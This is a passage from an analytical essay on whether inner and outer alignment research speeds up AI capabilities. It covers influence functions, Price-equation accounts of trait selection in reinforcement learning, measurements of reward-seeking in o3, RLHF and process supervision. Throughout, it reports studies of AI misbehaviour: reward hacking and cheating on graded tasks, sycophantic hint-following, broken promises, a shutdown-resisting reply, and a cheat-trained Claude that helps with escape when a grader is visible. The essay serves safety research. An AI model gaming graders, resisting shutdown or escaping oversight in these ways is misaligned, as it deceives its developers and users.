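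Most of the health gain belongs under alignment if the purpose is to explain what changed in the model, but for estimating spillover, it matters that more people may pay for a model that gives better medical advice. OpenAI says that it serves hundreds of millions of users with models trained on health data. The trait-trained model also refused more everyday requests than the baseline, 2.7% compared with 1.5%. Greater caution doesn't explain the overall result, because the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only the answers where neither model refused.

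This is also the best-documented path from research on misalignment to a capability gain. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite emergent misalignment as their reason for asking whether good behaviour could generalize in the same way. Emergent misalignment thus helped motivate a training method that, among other things, seems to make models better at programming. We can't tell how much sooner the method was developed as a result. OpenAI had already noticed that its models trained on a lot of health data did well on alignment tests, which also partly inspired the work.

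### Tracing and selecting training data

Developers would have less need for trial and error if they could find out which training texts cause a behaviour. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere tried to do this for large language models. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated how a model would change if a particular text were added to its training data. For a text z and some measure f of the model's behaviour,

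influence of z on f ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and ℓ is its loss on the text. From right to left, ∇ℓ describes how the loss on z changes as the weights change. H⁻¹ uses the curvature of the loss over all the training data to convert this into an estimate of where the weights would settle. ∇f then gives the effect of that change in the weights on the behaviour.

H is the difficult part because it has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with a billion weights, H would have 10¹⁸ entries. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation with much smaller matrices and applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest model it had been applied to before was an image model with 300 million.

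One test case was an AI assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training texts only shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, they shared its theme. The most influential was a scene from a novel in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, is reluctant to be left behind, and another described a man close to death in the desert. Larger models therefore seem to generalize at a more abstract level. The influence was spread over many texts, not concentrated in a small group.

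Grosse and colleagues did not train models on data chosen by influence, so their paper doesn't show whether the method could improve capability. But the formula works for any f, so if f measures success on a set of maths problems, the formula ranks texts by how much they should help with maths.

Other researchers have used a related calculation in this way. In 2024, Mengzhou Xia, Sadhika Malladi and colleagues released LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data. It takes a few examples of a target task and finds the training examples that would push the weights in a similar direction. The researchers selected 5% of about 270,000 examples for each target task, and training on that 5% often gave better results than training on all of them.

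LESS is adapted from TracIn, a method that Google researchers published in 2020, and not from Anthropic's work. TracIn compares the directions in which two examples push the weights at several points during training, without using H. Grosse and colleagues trace influence functions to a 1974 statistics paper and a 2017 paper that brought them into deep learning. Safety and capability researchers were therefore drawing on a shared set of methods, so this case is poor evidence of spillover from either group to the other. Anthropic's faster approximation could still have helped people select data, but LESS shows that they could do so without it.

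It is also unclear how well influence functions work on language models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings, partly because a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. Errors in influence estimates are probably a bigger problem for explaining why a model resists shutdown than for selecting data, since a team selecting data can check whether the model's score rises.

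### Gains, costs and missing measurements

| Result | What was measured | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial-trait training | +4.7 points in science and +7.1 in software engineering | Gain |
| Inoculation on flawed coding data | More correct solutions than the same data gives without inoculation | Gain |
| Selecting 5% of fine-tuning data | Often better than using all of it | Gain, but not from safety research |
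| Inoculation against emergent misalignment | GPQA and MMLU similar to uninoculated models | No change |
| Inoculation on data without the flaw | No significant loss on the task, though one model followed instructions less well | No change, with one exception |
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | Some drop on GPQA and MMLU, also seen with control data | Cost |
| Stopping fine-tuning early | Up to 10% of task performance lost in most cases | Cost |
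| Positive documents about AI in pretraining | 2 to 4 points lower on average | Cost |
| Tracing behaviour to training texts | No models trained on the selected texts | Unmeasured |
| Savings from not having to clean flawed data | No published estimate | Unmeasured |

Of the two gains that came from safety research, inoculation is a clear case of an inner finding that helps capability, because it changes what the model learns from the training answers without changing the answers themselves. Beneficial-trait training is a mixed case, but its control run suggests that the alignment gains came from the choice of reward, which is outer work. If the coding gain, the largest measured improvement in the table, came from the same source, it owes more to deciding what to reward than to understanding how models generalize.

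## Research on how reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking

The choice of reward matters because reinforcement learning now accounts for much of what models can do. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, compared three OpenAI models that had nearly the same loss after pretraining. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149. Kaplan attributes the difference to large-scale reinforcement learning, which he says can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of such training, in which capabilities kept improving with more computing power, with no sign of a plateau.

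Reinforcement learning can teach a model to seek reward from its grader, the process that scores its outputs. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what the grader will reward, even where that departs from what users or developers want. Most research on how reward-seeking arises is inner alignment research. This research concerns the stage of training that companies are most eager to improve, so if understanding training also helps advance capabilities, this is a good place to look for that effect.

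### Selection among outputs

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more likely, so any habit common among those answers also becomes more common, whether or not the developer wanted it.

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) call a trait a hitchhiker if training makes it more or less common although the reward doesn't target it. They compare this with a Soviet experiment in which a geneticist bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and curled tails. They show that a hitchhiker's spread follows the Price equation, which the biologist George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection.

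Let x be a prompt and a an output, and let Pr_t(x, a) be the probability of that pair at training step t. The trait score s_t(x, a) measures how much of the trait the pair shows. For a yes-or-no trait it is 1 or 0. The trait level T_t is the average score:

T_t = Σ Pr_t(x, a) s_t(x, a)

For a yes-or-no trait, T_t is simply the share of outputs that have it. An update to the model multiplies the probability of each pair by a factor

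ω_t(x, a) = Pr_{t+1}(x, a) / Pr_t(x, a)

The change in the trait level, ΔT_t = T_{t+1} − T_t, is then

ΔT_t = Cov(ω_t, s_t) + E[ω_t Δs_t]

E is an average over the model's outputs before the update. Cov is the covariance, E[ω_t s_t] − E[ω_t] E[s_t], which is positive when outputs with the trait gained more probability than outputs without it. Δs_t is s_{t+1} − s_t, the change in a given output's score.

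The covariance is the selection term. It relates the trait to how much the update reinforced each output, which usually correlates with reward because training reinforces what earns reward. The other term, transmission, is zero for any trait that people can read off the text, since a flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. Transmission can matter for traits that researchers measure in a model's internal signals, because training may change how the model represents them.

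### The same sums for two traits

Suppose that 10% of a model's outputs have some trait. Outputs with the trait succeed 80% of the time, and outputs without it succeed 50% of the time. In an idealized update, each output's probability is multiplied by its chance of success divided by the average chance:

average success = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53

new share with the trait = 0.1 × 0.8 / 0.53 = 0.151

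The Price equation gives the same answer. ω is 0.8 / 0.53 = 1.51 for outputs with the trait and 0.5 / 0.53 = 0.94 for the rest, and it averages 1. The covariance is 0.1 × 1.51 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.051, so the trait rises from 10% to about 15.1%. If the success rates stay the same, each update multiplies the odds of the trait by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, so about 22.1% of outputs have it after two updates, 54% after five, and 92% after ten.

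The arithmetic is the same whether the trait is "checks its work" or "guesses what the grader wants", so a developer can influence both by changing how often each succeeds. To reduce guessing, a developer can repair the tests so that guessing succeeds less often. If guessing succeeds only 50% of the time, the trait stays at 10%, and if it succeeds 40% of the time, one update reduces the trait to 8.2%. To increase checking, a developer can choose harder tasks. If unchecked answers succeed 20% of the time and checked ones still succeed 80% of the time, one update raises checking from 10% to 31%.

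So the mathematics is dual-use in the plainest sense. It's less clear that it gives a capability researcher anything new, because success is itself a trait. If we put an output's chance of success, r, in place of s, the idealized update raises average success by

Var(r) / E[r]

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much r differs between outputs. In the example this is 0.0081 / 0.53 = 0.015, so success rises from 53% to 54.5%. A developer who cares only about success doesn't need to know which traits produced the rise. If checking helps, training on the reward will make checking more common without anyone having thought of it.

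The formula implies that a model learns fastest from tasks on which some of its outputs do much better than others, but developers already knew this. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, has the model answer each prompt several times and compares the rewards, so the model learns nothing from a prompt if every answer earns the same reward.

The equation is more useful to a safety researcher. Guessing what the grader will score highly also raises the reward, so a rising reward curve looks the same whether the model is learning to do the task or to please the grader. To tell these apart, researchers have to define the unwanted trait, score outputs for it and track it separately. The equation applies to any trait, but it is most useful for traits that, unlike skill at the rewarded task, are hard to see in the reward.

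### How well the equation works on real models

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on small language models. In one experiment, a model with 0.5 billion parameters answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint from a supposed user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. The researchers varied how often the hints were right across training runs, from 10% to 90%, then gave every trained model wrong hints.

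Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. When the training hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end of training. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so following it could not have earned more reward than guessing. In each case, the Price equation accounted for the change in sycophancy to within 3.3 percentage points.

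The other experiment followed 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model as it trained on school maths problems. Features that were associated with correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Most of this change happened within the first three to five updates, but the model's accuracy kept improving after that. The predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. However, the researchers kept the transmission term at zero by freezing the layers in which they measured the features, which they acknowledge may be impractical in a real training run.

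A more important limit on spillover is that the equation doesn't forecast anything, because calculating ω requires the model from both before and after the update. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes between two saved versions of a model, and say that forecasting would require further assumptions about how the model and its traits evolve. A developer therefore can't use the equation to choose between two training plans without first running at least part of both.

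The idea was also available to people outside safety research. Soubki and colleagues cite a 1995 paper that applied the Price equation to genetic algorithms and a 2025 paper that used it to describe many learning algorithms within one framework. *PRICE-RL*, an algorithm for designing biological sequences, splits every update into a selection part, which reweights designs the model already produces, and a transmission part, which moves the model towards new ones. A controller adjusts the balance between them to suit the problem. The ratio of the two parts also serves as a warning of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *PRICE-RL* is a good example of dual use, since one number helps with both optimization and safety, but it is poor evidence of spillover because anyone could have taken the equation from biology.

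### Varied training and general strategies

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) examines the causes more closely. Apollo is an AI safety organization, and the paper also has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. Arguments about which traits training will favour have so far been mostly qualitative, and the researchers want measurements that can settle them. They hope to find the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause.

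One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Seeking reward is one such strategy, because almost every training environment has a grader.

A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a trick that works in only one environment starts out 100 times as common there as a general strategy that works everywhere. Training consists of 20 updates, and each update that rewards a strategy multiplies its odds against ordinary outputs by 1.6. If all 20 updates are in that one environment, both strategies grow equally and the trick stays 100 times as common. If the updates are spread evenly over ten environments, the trick gains from only two updates. The general strategy gains from all 20, provided that learning in one environment carries over to the others, and ends up about 47 times as common as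 the trick (1.6¹⁸ / 100).

*Physics of RL* studies this effect in a more careful toy model. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning can be very rare before training and still come to dominate if the training tasks are varied enough. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of initial rarity against the variety needed, so multiplying the variety by some constant factor offsets each tenfold drop in how common reward-seeking is at the start. The paper presents the link between variety and reward-seeking as a hypothesis.

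The prediction also holds for good general strategies, such as checking one's work or breaking a problem into parts. This is of little use to capability researchers, since developers already train on varied tasks to get general skills. The safety work adds the possibility that the same variety also makes a model a reward-seeker. If so, a developer who narrowed the training to prevent reward-seeking would probably lose some capability.

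### Where a model starts

How common a trait becomes in training depends on its starting frequency as well as the reward it earns. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, includes both factors in its behavioral selection model. In this model, a pattern of thought spreads to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets the pattern selected, and a prior over such patterns affects which of them become common. Geodesic, a group that studies the state of models just before heavy reinforcement learning, describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which traits that start out more common gain more. In the example above, one update adds 5.1 percentage points to a trait that starts at 10% but only about 0.6 points to one that starts at 1%.

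Making reward-seeking rare before reinforcement learning would delay its spread but not prevent it. The trait that starts at 1% needs ten updates to pass 50%, compared with five for the one that starts at 10%. Each tenfold reduction in a trait's starting frequency delays it by about five updates, after which it spreads as before.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to follow principles that included never gaming an evaluation. This reduced some forms of reward hacking and left the model's scores for science knowledge and instruction-following roughly unchanged. They then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks that models could pass by cheating. On one test, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%, and the models trained on the principles learned to cheat too. Rewarding adherence to the principles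 on other prompts at the same time didn't reduce the cheating. In a separate experiment that rewarded answers to harmful requests, the principles slowed the shift toward answering them but had made almost no difference by the end.

The starting point matters for skills too, and capability researchers have been studying it independently. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning for reasoning works partly by selecting among strategies that a model saw in pretraining, and that it can lead the model to use different strategies for different problems. Improving the strategies themselves was sometimes a secondary source of the gains. The paper concludes that varied pretraining data is important.

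Selection can't be the whole explanation if training also creates strategies that the model never used before. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) tests this in an artificial setting where the contents of the pretraining data are known exactly, and concludes that RL does build new strategies. The Price equation still holds when this happens, because a language model gives every output at least a tiny probability. But researchers estimate its terms from a few hundred or a few thousand sampled outputs. A strategy that appears once in a million outputs will almost certainly be missing from the sample, so the method could not warn of a new kind of reward-seeking until it was already fairly common.

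### Reward-seeking in an o3 training run

The selection account explains how reward-seeking could spread. But as long as the grader rewards the right things, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that does what its developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

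Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on synthetic documents such as news articles, memos and academic papers. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader prefers one style of Python code and that users prefer the alternative. For the other copy, they implied the reverse. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the models couldn't simply imitate an example. The researchers gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared their code.

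The measure is a gap in log-odds:

Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f)

f is a feature of the code, such as double quotation marks, and ¬f is the alternative. G is the grader and D is the opposing party, for example users or OpenAI's leadership. R(G_f, D_¬f) is how often the code has feature f when the model believes the grader wants f and the other party doesn't. The logit of a rate R is ln(R / (1 − R)), which stays sensitive to changes when a rate is near 0 or 1. A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference over the other party's.

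The method needed documents that gave the two parties opposed preferences. In early tests, the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred the other parties' preferences from it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. With opposed preferences, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models aimed to please.

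Højmark and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more. Their choices between two parties other than the grader changed little, so the models had not just become more responsive to instructions in general.

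Another test put the model's honesty in conflict with its task, which it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise it had made. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

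The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the earlier version and by about 68 in the later one. Training for reward hacking had a similar effect on gpt-oss-120b, another open OpenAI model: its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These effects are large but may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training, or a different kind. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested, and they can't rule out that some detail of the documents favoured one party.

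The study seems to have little capability spillover. Documents claiming that the grader rewards honesty lowered the later model's rate of broken promises to 9%, so documents about tidy code might in principle make its code tidier, but a company that wants tidy code can reward it directly. The study is mainly useful for finding out whether a model behaves well for the right reasons, which ordinary capability scores don't measure and most customers don't ask about.

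### A Claude model trained on flawed tasks

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a benchmark task broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of how flawed training tasks affect a model. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find and named the result Hacker Opus.

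Hacker Opus often cheated on benchmarks and other graded tasks, but it behaved no worse than ordinary Claude Opus on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. However, it would do such things if the prompt said that the task would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

This is very different from emergent misalignment, which spread to unrelated topics. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the model may see cheating as a way to pass its training and so have no reason to become bad in general, much as models stayed well behaved when a user had asked for insecure code for a class. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues instead that quick habits, such as an annoying writing style, carry over from training to ordinary use, while elaborate plans appear only where they achieve something. John Schulman,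 a co-founder of OpenAI, puts more weight on the type of grader. In his account, a model can cheat an automated test outright but can only flatter a grader that applies loose criteria, and models may treat people as the second kind of grader.

Astral Codex Ten points out that skills carry over from graded tasks to ordinary use, since companies would otherwise have no reason to train on them. So, as in CoinRun, skill and aim generalized differently, with the skill spreading widely and the misbehaviour mostly staying where the model had learned it.

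Of the safety studies in this area, this one comes closest to offering a way to improve capabilities. If researchers learned what confines the misbehaviour and how to confine it reliably, a company could keep training on flawed tasks and still sell a model that behaves well in ordinary use, much as inoculation prompting lets it keep flawed examples. This would save money but leave the safety problem unsolved, because the model would still misbehave whenever a task looked graded.

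### A capability study of the same process

We can compare these safety studies with one by researchers who set out to make training cheaper. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examines how reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. The weights are arranged in large tables of numbers called matrices. If W_0 is one such matrix before training and W_t is the same matrix at step t, the change is approximately

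W_t − W_0 ≈ σ_t u_t v_tᵀ

where u_t and v_t are lists of numbers and σ_t is a single number that gives the size of the change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the full change has 16.8 million entries, while u_t and v_t have only 8,192 between them. This simple part of the change accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning.

It also moved along a nearly straight line during training, so the researchers could estimate where it would end up from a short stretch at the beginning. Their method, AlphaRL, uses this estimate to speed up training by as much as 2.5 times while keeping more than 96% of the performance. The regularities held for eight models and seven training algorithms.

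This study addresses almost the same question as the safety research, which is what reinforcement learning changes in a model and how far that change can be predicted. The AlphaRL team measured reasoning scores and used the pattern to skip most of the training, while Højmark and colleagues measured whose preferences a model follows and showed that the problem grows with training. The subject didn't require either choice, and a safety team that had examined the weights first could have found the same straight line.

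This supports the premise that understanding training lets developers choose the result. But capability researchers found the regularity, so it isn't an example of spillover. It even suggests that spillover in this area may be small. Capability researchers are already studying how reinforcement learning changes models, so a safety researcher who finds a useful regularity may be only a few months ahead of them.

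Spillover could also run the other way, from capabilities research to safety research. Soubki and colleagues have no way to forecast traits, but AlphaRL forecasts weights. A developer could test the forecast model for reward-seeking before finishing the run, if that model behaves like the real one as well as matching its scores. The 96% figure doesn't establish that it does. Such testing would fit existing practice. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking signs of misalignment throughout reinforcement learning and using them to decide whether to continue or modify a run.

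Forecasting is probably also where the safety work will become most useful for capability. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced that Apollo Research had shifted its main aim from testing current models to understanding whether and how scheming will arise in future ones. A theory that could predict on the first day of training which traits will have spread by the last day would meet that aim. A company could also use it to decide on the first day which runs to abandon, and that could be worth a great deal when a run occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

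### Would agents with less reward-seeking be more useful?

An agent that cheats less is more reliable, and customers would pay for that, as in the earlier example of the 100-step job. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measured how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and 10% or more for several other companies' models. Gray Swan argues that the rate should be very close to zero because agents get many chances to cheat in an ordinary workday. If an agent had 20 chances a day and these rates applied to each, Fable 5.2 would cheat at least once on 57% of days and Astra on 15%.

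But the rates may not apply to ordinary work. nostalgebraist uses GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable every day and has found them overconfident and prone to error, but hasn't seen the elaborate cheating that people report from benchmarks. This agrees with the result for Hacker Opus. If cheating is mostly confined to tasks that look graded, removing it would do little for someone who wants help with a letter, but more for a programmer, because a coding job with automatic tests looks much like a training task.

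The gain also depends on how good the grader is. If the tests capture exactly what the user wants, a reward-seeker and an obedient model will produce the same work, so replacing one with the other gains nothing. If the tests are poor, the reward-seeker will pass them and leave the user with software that doesn't work. Reducing reward-seeking should therefore be most useful in fields where people find it hard to specify what they want.

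Some methods for reducing reward-seeking directly affect skill. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes a technique from the startup Goodfire that uses signals inside a model to reward it for how it solved a task as well as for its answer. In one test, models were given maths puzzles and a file of answers they were told not to open. With ordinary training, they learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire says its technique sharply reduces such cheating. The technique also discouraged image-recognition models from relying on misleading clues in medical scans, which could make them more accurate on scans from a new hospital. So far, Goodfire has tried it only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest. Because the technique changes what the model is rewarded for, it belongs at least partly to outer alignment research.

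The benefit can be hard for a developer to see. Højmark and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader during training tasks. The model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. It may have lost some real ability or stopped earning reward it didn't deserve, and the fall in reward doesn't distinguish the two. A company that judged the change by training reward would reject it either way. To find out whether the model had become more useful, the company would have to score the same work with tests the model couldn't cheat.

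## The spillover record of research on training objectives

Inner alignment research has produced a few measured capability gains and several plausible ones. To judge whether that is a lot, we can compare it with outer alignment research, whose contributions include the method that turned language models into chatbots.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

People can usually tell which of two replies they prefer, even though nobody can write a formula for a helpful one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these preferences into a reward. Paul Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents, and alignment researchers at OpenAI then applied it to language models.

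*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this feedback to turn its 2020 language model, GPT-3, into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers to prompts. It then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt. From these rankings the team trained a second network, the reward model, which gives an answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The scores are meant to predict people's choices:

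P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

If A scores one point higher than B, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. If A scores two points higher, the chance is 88%.

Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. A reward model is only an approximation of what people like, and a model that chases its score too hard can end up with strange answers that the reward model overrates. So the training maximizes the average of

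r(x, y) − β ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π is the probability that the new model gives to the answer and π₀ is the probability that the imitation-trained model gave to it. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer 100 times as likely, the penalty is about 0.46 points.

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples that helped it follow instructions. Contractors who hadn't produced any of the training data had similar preferences. Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model in two rounds took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training.

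### Usefulness and ability

The small model was more useful for the requests that OpenAI's customers were sending, though not necessarily more capable. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to continue text, and in text a request is often followed by more requests. When the prompt asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT started telling the story.

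OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes training on human feedback as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, since fine-tuning used too little data and computation to teach it much. Other tests support this. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), models had to follow feedback about removing offensive words from a sentence. The largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, the largest InstructGPT 35.6%, and the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT 2.5%, so model size mattered far more than human feedback on this task. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams as 73.7% before training on human feedback and 74.0% after.

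Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, offer a way to compare such techniques. If a model trained with computation C performs as well with the technique as a model trained with computation C′ would without it, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

They estimate a gain of more than 3,900 for InstructGPT at following instructions, more than 130 on three other benchmarks, and nothing on many others. The first number is easy to misread because it is based on contractors' preferences, which the training directly optimized. Making GPT-3 bigger hardly improved this score, so any real improvement converts into an enormous multiple. Adding examples to GPT-3's prompt helped more than making the model 130 times as large.

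InstructGPT therefore gained few new capabilities by Shah and colleagues' standard. But a product that millions of people want to use can still speed up AI progress by attracting money.

### Christiano's defence and the replies

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends the work he did on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He argues that the simplest plausible plans for alignment have people evaluate what an AI system does and train it to do what they rate highly. Such plans may fail because some consequences are hard to evaluate, or because a system could cause a disaster before anyone can correct it. Christiano wanted researchers to work on those problems, but before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical. Work on RLHF showed that it was practical and supplied components for more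 ambitious methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

He thinks the spillover was small because imitating good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and because other people would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He guesses that his part in RLHF and in OpenAI's early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* appeared two months after ChatGPT, and a commenter on the post found the claim baffling. The commenter thought that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that no capability-focused company had built its own RLHF system in the meantime except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. The commenter thought it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and brought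 roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI.

Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. As evidence, he said he had seen only modest differences between two earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that reviewers rated highest, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a reward model. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the two may have had different training data, and text-davinci-002 had also learned from human ratings.

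The commenter later brought up Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users in early 2023. If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, its behaviour would suggest that imitation alone doesn't produce a product a company can sell. But the commenter was guessing that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF, and another participant thought Microsoft had just done the training badly.

Christiano and the commenter disagreed less when they tried to express the effect of releasing ChatGPT in time. Christiano estimated it at one to four weeks, and the commenter at eight to sixteen. RLHF accounts for only part of either estimate, since OpenAI also chose to release the product. Anthropic had trained a similar assistant earlier and kept it for research.

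Some of the lost time may also be regained later. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano guesses that improving AI agents enough to speed up progress by one day now would slow it by half a day later, because the easy improvements would already have been made. He also thinks a day when AI is very powerful is worth about twice as much for safety as a day now, so the gain would cancel the loss (0.5 × 2 = 1). But he considers any later slowdown from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable, and if it were only 0.2 days, the net loss would be 0.6 of a present day.

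I̶t seems likely that somebody would have built a popular assistant without alignment research, though later.

By 2021, teams with no particular interest in alignment had fine-tuned language models on collections of standard tasks written as instructions, such as FLAN and T0. Ouyang and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 on each, and their contractors preferred InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. GPT-3 trained only to imitate the contractors' answers also did slightly better than either version. So capability researchers were already working towards the same product, but with a worse method. DeepMind had also published Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback, two months before ChatGPT, although alignment researchers were involved in that too. I think this evidence suggests that without RLHF, a similar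 product would have arrived months later, rather than years.

 

By the same reasoning, if other people would soon have developed RLHF anyway, alignment researchers brought its safety uses forward by only a few months. Christiano accepts this and says most research matters because it makes things happen sooner.

### Process supervision

A model can reach the right answer to a maths problem through bad reasoning, and a reward for the final answer alone will reinforce that reasoning. Process supervision gives feedback on every step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared it with outcome supervision, which uses only the final answer.

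For "Let's Verify Step by Step", researchers had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to competition math problems, one step per line. Contractors marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, producing 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict the labels. It scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. A solution with ten steps at 0.95 each scores 0.60, but if one step drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.06.

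To test the reward model, the team generated many solutions to each problem and submitted the one with the highest score. This solved 78.2% of 500 test problems, compared with about 72% for a reward model trained on final answers. The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the team also ran smaller experiments with identical solutions, in which a large reward model replaced the human labellers. Process supervision gave better results at every quantity of data. On recent science and maths exams, 72.9% of answers were correct with process supervision and 63.8% with outcome supervision.

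Davidson and colleagues convert the gain of about 8 percentage points in the smaller experiments into a compute-equivalent gain of about 8. Pretraining with 200 times as much compute had raised the score by 20 points, so 8 points correspond to 200^(8/20), or about 8.

An alignment tax, as safety researchers use the term, is the performance a developer gives up by choosing a safer method. Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision, which grades each step of a model's reasoning, is safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse. They also argue that its alignment tax is negative, meaning that it improves performance. However, safety was only one of their reasons for the work. In a talk on OpenAI's forum, Lightman described it as a project of MathGen, a team trying to make language models better at hard reasoning problems. Such a team might well have tried grading the steps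 to improve maths scores, even with no interest in alignment.

### What later reasoning models used

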